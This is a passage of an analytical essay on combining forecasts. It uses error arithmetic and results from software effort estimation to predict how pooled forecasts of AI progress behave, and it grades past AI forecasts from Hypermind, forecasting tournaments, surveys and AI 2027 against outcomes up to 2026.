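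Adding a less accurate source can reduce error more than adding an equally accurate one if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing source. For example, if a team has one unbiased source with a variance of 1, averaging it with a second source of equal quality, with errors correlated at r = 0.6, lowers the variance of the mean to (1 + 1 + 1.2)/4 = 0.80. A second source with twice the variance but independent errors lowers it to (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, and unequal weights would lower it further. This is the arithmetic behind Jørgensen's advice to combine experts with formal models, even where the models are less accurate.

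But a low correlation can also mean that the sources are unreliable. In Broomell and Budescu's model, less reliable judges are less correlated because random slips make their answers differ. Suppose carelessness adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each of the ten sources with r = 0.6. The total variance of each source rises from 1 to 2, the shared part stays at 0.6, and r falls to 0.3. The effective number of sources rises from 1.6 to 2.7, yet the expected squared error of the mean also rises, from 0.89 to 0.99. The effective number compares the group with independent sources of the same quality, so it doesn't measure how accurate the sources are.

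### Bracketing and the spread of the estimates

The formula describes what to expect over many tasks. For a single task, the gain from averaging depends on where the estimates lie.

Suppose two developers estimate that the refund button will take 30 and 50 hours, and it takes 45. Their errors are 15 and 5 hours, an average of 10, but the mean of their estimates, 40, is off by only 5. One estimate is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. Whenever two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging them reduces the expected error by the smaller of the two errors, here 5 hours. If the estimates are 30 and 40 instead, the errors are still 15 and 5 hours, but both estimates are too low. Their mean, 35, is off by 10, so averaging doesn't reduce the error.

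Averaging two estimates gives a smaller error, on average, than using a typical one of the two, provided they sometimes fall on opposite sides of the truth. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* named this bracketing and described experiments in which people commonly thought that averaging gains nothing.

Bias and correlation both make bracketing rarer. If errors follow a bell curve, two unbiased, independent sources bracket the truth half the time. In the running example, the bias of half a day reduces this to 43%, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it further to 26%.

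For squared errors there is an exact rule for any number of estimates:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the estimates − spread of the estimates

The spread is the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean. The rule follows from splitting each estimate's error into two parts, its difference from the mean and the mean's difference from the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the spread, plus the squared error of the mean, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because the estimates' differences from their mean sum to zero.

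The five estimates for the refund button were 30, 35, 40, 50 and 120 hours, with a mean of 55. Their spread, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 1,100. If the task takes 45 hours, the estimates have an average squared error of 1,200. Subtracting the spread leaves a squared error of 100 for the mean, which misses by 10 hours. If the forgotten accounting changes bring the work to 105 hours, the average squared error is 3,600, so the mean has a squared error of 2,500 and misses by 50 hours. Averaging removes the same amount of squared error in both cases, but the amount left is 25 times as large in the second.

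The rule guarantees that the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. It doesn't guarantee that the mean beats most of the estimates or is close to the truth. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* shows that the same guarantee holds for a wide class of scoring rules. It also reports results from a forecasting class, where the mean forecast beat 67.8% of the students on one question and 91.5% over five questions combined. The share probably rose because different students got lucky on each question, while the mean was never among the worst.

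The spread also shows how much averaging can still achieve. On average, the spread equals (1 − r)s² × (1 − 1/n), so averaging two sources achieves half of the possible gain and averaging ten achieves nine tenths. Armstrong describes a study by Batchelor and Dua of 22 economists who forecast growth, inflation, profits and unemployment. Averaging two of them reduced the mean squared error by 9.2%. The possible reduction was therefore about 18.4%, and averaging ten should have reduced the error by 16.6%, close to the 16.4% the study found. More than four fifths of the squared error was shared, so however many similar economists were averaged, the root mean squared error would have fallen by at most about 10%.

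### What the median guarantees

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked twelve students to estimate the height of the Royal Palace in Oslo. The answers, in meters, were 10, 15, 15, 20, 21, 23, 30, 40, 60, 75, 120 and 370. Before looking at them, the two researchers bet that the median would be at least as close to the truth as half of the answers. The median was 26.5 meters and the palace is 25 meters high, so the median was closer than any student's estimate.

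The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual estimates, because whichever side of the median the truth is on, the estimates on the other side can't be closer to it than the median is.

The mean offers no such protection. The answer of 370 pulled it up to about 67 meters, and nine of the twelve students were closer to the true value. The mean still satisfied the rule about squared errors. Its miss of 42 meters was also smaller than the students' average miss of 49, but that average was high mainly because of one student.

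The median does worst when everyone errs in the same direction. If the palace were only 9 meters high, all twelve answers would be too high. The median would miss by 17.5 meters, with six students closer and six further off. It would be no more accurate than a typical member of the group, as happened with the web professionals.

The median offers this protection but makes less use of the other estimates. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of ten independent sources in the running example has an expected squared error of about 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the mean. With r = 0.6, the figures are 0.91 and 0.89. When most of the error is shared, the choice between mean and median matters little, unless some of the estimates are wild.

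In Cooke's panels, one averaged forecast missed a small true value by about eight orders of magnitude. Extreme errors kept appearing as Cooke added more forecasts, so the average error never stabilized. The error formula assumes a variance with a stable value, so it is of little use for data like these. Averaging the experts' median estimates was only slightly better than picking an expert at random.

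### When the event happens only once

A software team can learn b, s and r from its finished tasks. But a milestone such as AI that outperforms most professionals arrives once, if at all, so forecasters can't separate the two parts of the shared error.

Suppose the units in the running example are years, and a thousand forecasters with r = 0.6 predict one milestone. Their individual errors almost cancel, but their mean forecast turns out to be 1.2 years too late. They may have a bias of 0.5 years and have been unlucky by another 0.7, perhaps because of an unexpected breakthrough, or they may always be 1.2 years too late. A single outcome fits both explanations equally well, and asking more forecasters would not show which is right.

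If the whole 1.2 years is bias, the forecasters should subtract it from their next forecast. If only 0.5 years is bias, subtracting 1.2 would make that forecast 0.7 years too early on average, which is worse than the 0.5 years too late it would be without any correction.

Many outcomes make it possible to distinguish bias from chance error. For ten sources with r = 0.6, the chance error of the mean is typically 0.8 on one task. Averaged over forty tasks with unrelated errors, it shrinks to about 0.13, so a bias of 0.5 is easy to see. But the formula for the effective number of sources also applies to tasks. If the errors on forty milestones had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, because they all depended on the general pace of AI progress, those forty outcomes would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

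Before the outcome is known, forecasters can only compare their estimates, and they learn even less from that. The spread of the estimates reflects individual error, but not bias or shared chance error, which move all the estimates together. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that tries to separate noise from useful disagreement in a single set of forecasts, but it leaves out bias because nobody can estimate bias for a one-off question without outcomes.

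Two panels of ten forecasts can look equally scattered but differ greatly in accuracy. The panel from the example has a bias of 0.5 and r = 0.6. A second panel has no bias and independent errors with a variance of 0.4. Both have an expected spread of 0.36, but the expected squared error of the mean is 0.89 for the first panel and 0.04 for the second. The usual margin of error, which divides the standard deviation of the forecasts by the square root of their number, would be about 0.2 years for both, although the typical miss for the first panel's mean is 0.94 years.

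Close agreement can even go with lower accuracy. In the running example, ten independent sources have a more accurate mean than ten with r = 0.6, although their expected spread is 0.90 rather than 0.36. The web company's group D also began with the closest agreement and the largest error.

The evidence on real experts is mixed. Clemen's review mentions a study of accounting and auditing tasks by Alison Ashton, in which more consensus generally went with greater accuracy. Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. One of his results may explain the difference. He checked whether the true values fell inside the experts' 90% confidence ranges. Experts whose ranges succeeded and failed on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be the better ones on panels that did well overall, but the worse ones on poor panels. Cooke needed the true values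 to tell which kind of panel he had.

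## What do the software results predict for AI forecasts?

If the software findings carry over, forecasts of AI progress should show the five patterns below. Each is listed with the reason to expect it and a result that would count against it.

1. A pooled forecast is more accurate than the typical forecaster. In most of the software tests, the combined estimate had less error than its average source. A pool that removed almost none of the typical forecaster's error over many questions would count against this.
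2. A pooled forecast does not reliably beat the best forecaster. MacDonell and Shepperd's average of three sources beat the best source in one test and narrowly lost to it in the other. A pool that regularly beat the person with the best earlier record would count against this.
3. A source that uses a different method adds more than another source of the same kind. The error formula implies this if the new method goes wrong on different occasions, which is why Jørgensen recommends combining experts with models. If a sixth survey improved a pool of five surveys as much as a first model did, that would count against it.
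4. A bias that all the forecasters share survives pooling. In the formula, b² does not shrink as sources are added, and the twenty web professionals' mean was as far off as their typical estimate. If AI forecasters have such a bias, their pool will miss in the same direction on question after question. Misses that fell equally often on both sides would suggest that they have none.
5. Stated ranges are too narrow. This is one of the findings that Jørgensen considers well supported for software. If forecasters' 90% ranges contained nine outcomes out of ten, the prediction would be wrong.

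### What follows from mathematics alone

The guarantees for the mean and the median in this list would hold for forecasts on any subject, and so would the fact that averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. But we can't work out from mathematics alone how much pooling forecasts will help, or whether AI forecasters share a bias.

The benefit of adding a different method depends partly on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the existing forecasts. Suppose five experts make unbiased forecasts whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The mean of their forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.68, and adding a sixth similar expert lowers this to 0.67. Adding an equally accurate model instead, whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the experts' errors, lowers the expected squared error of a plain average to 0.56. Even a model with the same correlation but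 twice the error variance would lower it to 0.61. But if the model's builders took their main assumptions from the same experts, its errors might also have a correlation of 0.6 with theirs, and an equally accurate model would then help no more than a sixth expert. Only evidence about AI forecasts can show which case is closer to the truth.

Mathematics alone also can't settle whether a pooled forecast beats the best forecaster. The pool will easily win over many questions if all the forecasters are equally good and err independently, but the pool will usually lose if one forecaster is far better than the rest. When a hundred people forecast a single date, somebody will almost always be closer than the median, if only by luck, so a fair test has to pick the best forecaster from earlier results, before anyone knows the outcome.

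### Why ranges may be too narrow

The prediction about ranges depends only on how people forecast. Jørgensen reports that software estimators' 90% ranges contain the actual effort only 60–70% of the time. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes several experiments with similar or worse results.

| Who gave the ranges | Share of ranges that should contain the outcome | Share that did |
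|---|---|---|
| Software professionals, first 10 of 30 tasks | 90% | 64% |
| The same professionals, last 10 tasks | 90% | 81% |
| Students with a programming assignment | 98% | 57% |
| Software professionals working alone, one project | 90% | 10% |
| Software professionals in teams, the same project | 90% | 40% |

The last two rows concern a single project, which may have gone unusually badly. But people also seem to pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. In another experiment, researchers asked four groups for 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% ranges respectively, and all four gave ranges of about the same width. The people who receive estimates may encourage this. When software managers compared a developer whose 90% ranges were right 80% of the time with one whose narrower ranges were right only 60% of the time, most thought the second developer was more skilled. Readers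 of AI forecasts may also favor forecasters who give narrower ranges.

People who forecast distant AI milestones are at a disadvantage because they get almost no feedback on their accuracy. The professionals in the first two rows learned the actual hours after every task, and their ranges were still too narrow at the end. Many AI forecasters are outsiders to the work they forecast, which might help them. In another study, software developers judged the uncertainty of a colleague's estimates much more realistically than developers judged the uncertainty of their own. But those developers could see how far off their colleague's earlier estimates had been, and no comparable record exists for the largest AI milestones.

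### How the conditions differ

Software teams finish many tasks and soon find out how accurate their estimates were. Nobody has such a track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, drafted by language models and checked by researchers. They add that someone who forecasts next year's test scores well may still be poor at distant, vaguely defined questions. Since nobody can tell who the best forecaster is on such questions, it hardly matters in practice whether that person would be more accurate than a pool.

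AI milestones are also harder to define than software effort. Some developers estimate the most likely number of hours and others the number they would need if nothing went wrong, but they can count the hours once the task is done. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. The average of the two dates, about 2081, doesn't forecast either milestone.

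Even with a fixed definition, different wordings moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Software estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which 74 professionals estimated the same tasks, with half the group answering in work hours and half in workdays. For the smaller task, the estimates averaged 45 hours in the work-hours group and the equivalent of 88 hours in the workdays group. When everyone in a survey reads the same wording, their answers share any error it causes, so a larger survey won't remove it.

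AI forecasters also differ from software companies in having only one history to learn from. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen advise companies to build simple estimation models from their own past projects, because the relation between a project's size and its effort varies from one workplace to another. A large government organization once planned a software project from a single earlier one, which had gone exceptionally well because its team was unusually skilled. The new project was more ordinary and ran far over its budget and schedule. AI forecasters face a similar risk when they extend a recent trend, because they can't compare it with other histories to see whether the recent pace is exceptional.

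Measures of AI progress also become less useful as models improve. According to Sarma and colleagues, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, when the test came out in 2020. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test was of little use for comparing them. Surveys, forecasting platforms and models of AI progress all depend on a few such measures, so using a different method is less certain to bring different errors than it is in software estimation.

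### Too early or too late?

Software bidders tend to predict completion too early, but there is little reason to expect the same bias in AI forecasts. The bidders' bias arises largely because clients pick the cheapest offers. For some typical software projects with five to ten bidders, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that a company add about 15% to its estimate to compensate. The organizers of an expert survey count all the answers, so this kind of selection does not occur.

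Without competitive bidding, the software bias is weaker and sometimes reverses. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general bias in estimates of small software tasks, but a median overrun of about 20% in projects of at least 100 hours. Restaurant staff overstate how long guests will wait for a table, because guests get angry if they wait longer than promised. The consequences of being wrong probably differ among AI forecasters too. A company that wants to raise money may gain from predicting an early date, while academics may fear looking foolish if they predict one.

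Cotra's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, described earlier, erred in the opposite direction from the bidders, because AI improved faster than the forecasters expected. The 30 percent overrun in software projects is therefore not a reason to move AI dates back by 30 percent. The software results predict that pooling forecasts won't remove a bias the forecasters share, but not whether that bias will make the dates too early or too late.

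### Routine tasks or giant projects?

Jørgensen lists very large, complicated software projects among the problems that estimation research has not solved. Estimators have little relevant experience or data for them, and the work depends on many organizations and systems that affect each other. AI that outperforms most professionals fits this description well, because nothing like it has happened before and its arrival depends on chip makers, investors and governments as well as researchers.

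In one way such a milestone is even harder to forecast. The builders of a giant software system can list the activities they expect and look for ones they have forgotten, but nobody has a complete list of the steps that lead to AI of this kind. Discussion helped at the web company largely because it uncovered forgotten activities, so it may help less with AI forecasts.

Overruns on large projects also vary widely in size. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that overruns follow a power law, which makes extreme cases far more common than a bell curve would. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects in which the median overrun was around 0% and the mean was 107%. A project can't take less than zero hours, but it can take many times longer than planned, and every delay leaves more time for something else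 to go wrong. If errors in forecasting AI milestones follow a similar pattern, a few enormous misses will dominate the average error, and a pool's accuracy on ten or twenty questions will be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

Other AI forecasts look more like routine estimates. Researchers measure time horizons and test scores every few months, so a forecast for the end of the year can soon be checked. For projects without useful precedents, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen similarly recommend starting the work, measuring the progress and extrapolating from it. They think few models, if any, do better. The method fails if the remaining work is very different from what came before, but that is less likely over six months than over twenty years. The predictions that depend on AI forecasting resembling software estimation should therefore hold best for short-term, measurable questions, which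 unfortunately include few of the milestones that matter most.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Developers may fit their work to the estimate, as the British team that met its estimates so exactly probably did. The tendency of work to expand to fill the time available is known as Parkinson's law. In a study of software teams that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, productivity was higher when clients had negotiated the planned time down by up to 20% than when teams kept their original estimates. Deeper cuts tended to lower productivity again. Low estimates can also reduce quality. In one experiment, programmers made more errors when the estimate was set 40% below what their earlier work suggested.

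One company paid its project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates, and accuracy improved greatly the following year. The leaders submitted estimates they were almost certain to meet, then spent the spare hours on extra testing, training and documentation. The company soon dropped the bonus. Such effects can also favor experts over models in field studies. Jørgensen points out that experts' estimates can influence the work when a team plans by them, while researchers who calculate estimates from a model afterwards do so too late to affect it.

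AI forecasts may also affect the outcomes they predict, although no single team controls the pace of AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed development up, and that forecasts of slow progress may do the reverse. Forecasts can also provoke regulation that changes the course of development. Their only detailed example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The example shows that a forecast can become a target, but not how large the effect is for AI.

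Such an effect would change everyone's error by the same amount. Suppose three people forecast a milestone for 2030, 2034 and 2038, and without publication it would arrive in 2036. The median forecast would then be two years too early. If publishing it attracts enough investment to bring the milestone forward to 2035, the median is one year too early. If it instead alarms regulators, who delay the milestone to 2038, the median is four years too early. A test of the forecasters' accuracy would give three different results, even though their knowledge and the spread of their forecasts were the same in each case. Nobody could work out from the actual date how much of the error publication had caused or prevented. Forecasts of test scores a few months ahead are probably less affected, because new investment and laws usually take longer than that to have an effect.

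## How accurate have pooled forecasts of AI progress been?

These predictions can be tested only on AI forecasts that have come due, and few have. Sarma and colleagues count this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. Most forecasts that can be scored concern test results a year or two ahead, a few concern company revenue, and some concern a set of famous mathematical problems.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of test scores

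In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting platform. The crowd predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of several tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) concentrates on two of the tests, MMLU and MATH (a collection of problems from mathematics contests).

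In the first year, the pooled forecast for the top score on MATH was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, far into the upper tail of the predicted distribution. Most of the improvement came from a single system, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

Steinhardt then began forecasting too, and compared his own and the crowds' forecasts from the summer of 2022 with the scores of June 2023. AI reached 69.6% on MATH, slightly below Steinhardt's median, and 86.4% on MMLU, slightly above his median. The crowd on the prediction platform Metaculus gave very similar forecasts and did a little better. Hypermind's crowd was about right on MATH, but its July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result again fell far outside the crowd's forecast range.

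Hypermind and Metaculus both pooled many people's forecasts of the same number in the same summer, so pooling can't explain why Metaculus did so much better. A Hypermind participant suggested two reasons in a comment under Steinhardt's article. The traders there seemed less informed, and the site showed everyone the current record, which may have acted as a shared anchor and pulled their forecasts down toward it.

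Two tests are a very small sample, and these two were not independent, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the MATH record.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The institute reports that 38 of the questions had known outcomes by mid-2025.

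The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and only about 3% of the participants would have been less accurate. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, that puts the median ahead of roughly five participants in six.

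This is the clearest support so far for the first prediction, that a pool is more accurate than its typical member. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

The tournament's forecasts were much less accurate on AI. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the results AI later achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

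| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, superforecasters more than experts. But both overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. The participants therefore shared errors whose direction depended on the subject.

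### How a median can do well and still miss

The median improved accuracy a lot even though the same people were very wrong about AI. An invented tournament shows how this can happen. Three forecasters each give probabilities for 38 questions, and their score on each question is the squared difference between their probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

On each of 34 questions about unlikely events, none of which happens, two of the three forecasters give probabilities of 2% and 5%, and the third carelessly gives 40%. The forecasters take turns being the careless one. On the remaining four questions, which are about AI, all the events happen, and the forecasters give 2%, 10% and 18%.

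| | 34 other questions | 4 AI questions | All 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecaster | 0.054 | 0.81 | 0.134 |
| Median of the three | 0.003 | 0.81 | 0.088 |
| Rule that gives 5% on the others and 50% on AI | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.029 |

The median of the three forecasts had 35% less error than the average forecaster across the tournament. All of that gain came from the 34 questions on which only one forecaster at a time made a careless error. On AI, all three were wrong together, so taking the median didn't help. A simple rule that used no special information about the other questions, but had less error on AI, won easily.

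The real tournament may have worked in a similar way, but the published summary doesn't give enough detail to tell. It has no separate scores on AI questions for the median forecast or for trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI systems' scores fit neither description, and a rule that predicted no change would have been badly wrong about all of them. Individuals still failed to beat that rule overall, which suggests that AI questions contributed little to the forecasters' final scores.

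So the tournament supports the first prediction for forecasting in general but doesn't show whether it holds for AI. The four AI results fit the fourth prediction, that pooling doesn't remove a bias the forecasters share.

### A crowd that was about right

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, published a survey asking what AI would achieve by the end of that year. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior. Nearly three quarters had worked or studied in AI, but most of those for five years or less. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The pooled forecast was the median of the participants' median predictions, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress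 in 2026*.

This pool's forecasts of test scores did well. Its forecast for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard math problems with answers a computer can check, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Its forecasts were nearly exact for a test of machine-learning research, 13 points too low for computer use, 20 points too low for cybersecurity, and 7 points too high for software repairs.

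The FrontierMath result was partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median made after it was about 10% above. Because these errors were in opposite directions, the combined median was almost exactly right. If the survey had opened two weeks later, it would have missed the earlier group, whose median was too low.

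The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also tests the fifth prediction, that ranges will be too narrow. Across seven questions, forecasters gave 906 valid ranges that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time. About 77% did, which is better than software estimators usually do. The share was lowest for revenue, at 58%, and highest for software repairs, at 87%. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. Still, the result counts against the prediction, at least for questions settled within a year.

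The published rankings include only individual forecasters, so they don't show whether the pool beat the best of them. One good year is a poor guide to later accuracy. Cotra came third in this survey, but her January 2026 forecast of time horizons soon looked much too low.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more experienced members, but its median forecasts have been less accurate. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the results came out, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

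Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. The site changes its problems over time, so the two figures may refer to different sets. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the best earlier models had solved one each. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 therefore amounts to about two problems. That was too low, but the difference was only three problems, which is less dramatic than the percentages make it seem.

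The panel missed by more on FrontierMath. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, so its median must have been below that. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's readers had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, months before the panel forecast a lower score for the end of 2026. The choice of forecasters seems to have mattered more here than their number or seniority.

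The panel's spring 2026 forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon don't close until the end of December, but the public's median is already too low. Todd had forecast 6 hours, well above the experts' and superforecasters' medians, and in October considered that on track. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected the horizon to reach 8 hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

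Forecasts of AI's use at work and of AI companies' revenue were also too low, but by less than forecasts of test results. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

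### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest error concerns mathematics. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to its *FAQ*. More than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences took part in the last survey. Todd reports that they gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem like the seven famous ones for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

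In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed.

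The researchers' median was therefore 28 years too late. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel seems to have done far better. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. That forecast was on the right side of 50% and would do well under a scoring rule.

But the two groups answered different questions. The panel's question also counted solutions found with AI's help, which is easier than AI finding the solution itself. A 60% forecast for 2040 also doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought 2026 was, and they may have thought it almost impossible. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. It is quite possible that the panel was nearly as surprised as the surveyed researchers, and that the wording of its question hid this.

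### Forecasts that were too fast, or about right

The best-known forecast that expected too much progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could reach superintelligence within about three years, and it includes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with what happened. They divided the actual progress on each measure by the progress in the scenario, so 100% means that progress matched the scenario. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at roughly 65%. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data gave about 75%. At 65%, a change that the scenario placed twelve months after publication would take about eighteen months, and at 75% it would take sixteen.

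The two were grading their own work, and the result depends on choices they had to make. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over single predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. Time horizons had moved at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, which contained a mistake. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue, predicting that OpenAI would earn $18 billion a year when the company reached about $20 billion.

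*AI 2027* is one group's scenario, not a pooled forecast. It follows the path the group considered most likely, although the group's median date was later. Still, it shows that a pool could have included people who erred in the other direction. The experts' and superforecasters' medians on FrontierMath, the time horizon and the Millennium Prize problems had hardly any such people to balance them.

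Leaders of AI companies also predicted progress too early. Todd judges that they were only a little too optimistic, and that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to eighteen. The website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), is harsher and counts four of five settled predictions as missed. Three of those came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce, each by or in 2025. But a verdict of "missed" doesn't distinguish a forecast that was three months early from one that was thirty years early. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

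Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The AI Digest's readers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Predicting little change is often easy, as the no-change rule showed in the tournament, but these forecasts are still evidence against the idea that people underestimate everything about AI.

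### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts that have usable numbers. A minus sign means the forecast was too low or too slow, and a plus sign means it was too high or too fast.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | − |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | − |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of the four AI results | 9.7% on average | All four happened | − |
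| Tournament experts, 2022 | Chance of the four AI results | 24.6% on average | All four happened | − |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | 2026 | − |
| AI Digest readers, about the start of 2025 | Machine-learning research (RE-Bench), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
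| | Computer use (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | − |
| | Cybersecurity (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | − |
| | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | + |
| | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | − |
| | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | + |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | + |
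| | OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | − |
| | Overall pace | 100% | 65%, later 75% | + |
| Expert panel, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% | 94% by September | − |
| | Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% | Happened in 2026 | Right side of 50% |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | − |
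| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Open |
| Most forecasters | Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | − |
| Superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | − |
| Most forecasters | Large effects on output and jobs by now | None | None | About right |

The minus signs clearly outnumber the plus signs. Some of the imbalance comes from which forecasts can be scored in 2026. The forecasters themselves may also contribute to it, as the next section discusses.

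### Which forecasts can be scored

Forecasts that are too late can be identified sooner than forecasts that are too early. Suppose experts expect ten discoveries in 2040, but five arrive in 2026 and five in 2054. The forecasts are 14 years too late for half the discoveries and 14 years too early for the rest, so they have no bias on average. But anyone who scores them in 2026 will see only the five discoveries that arrived 14 years before the forecast date, because the opposite errors won't show until at least 2040.

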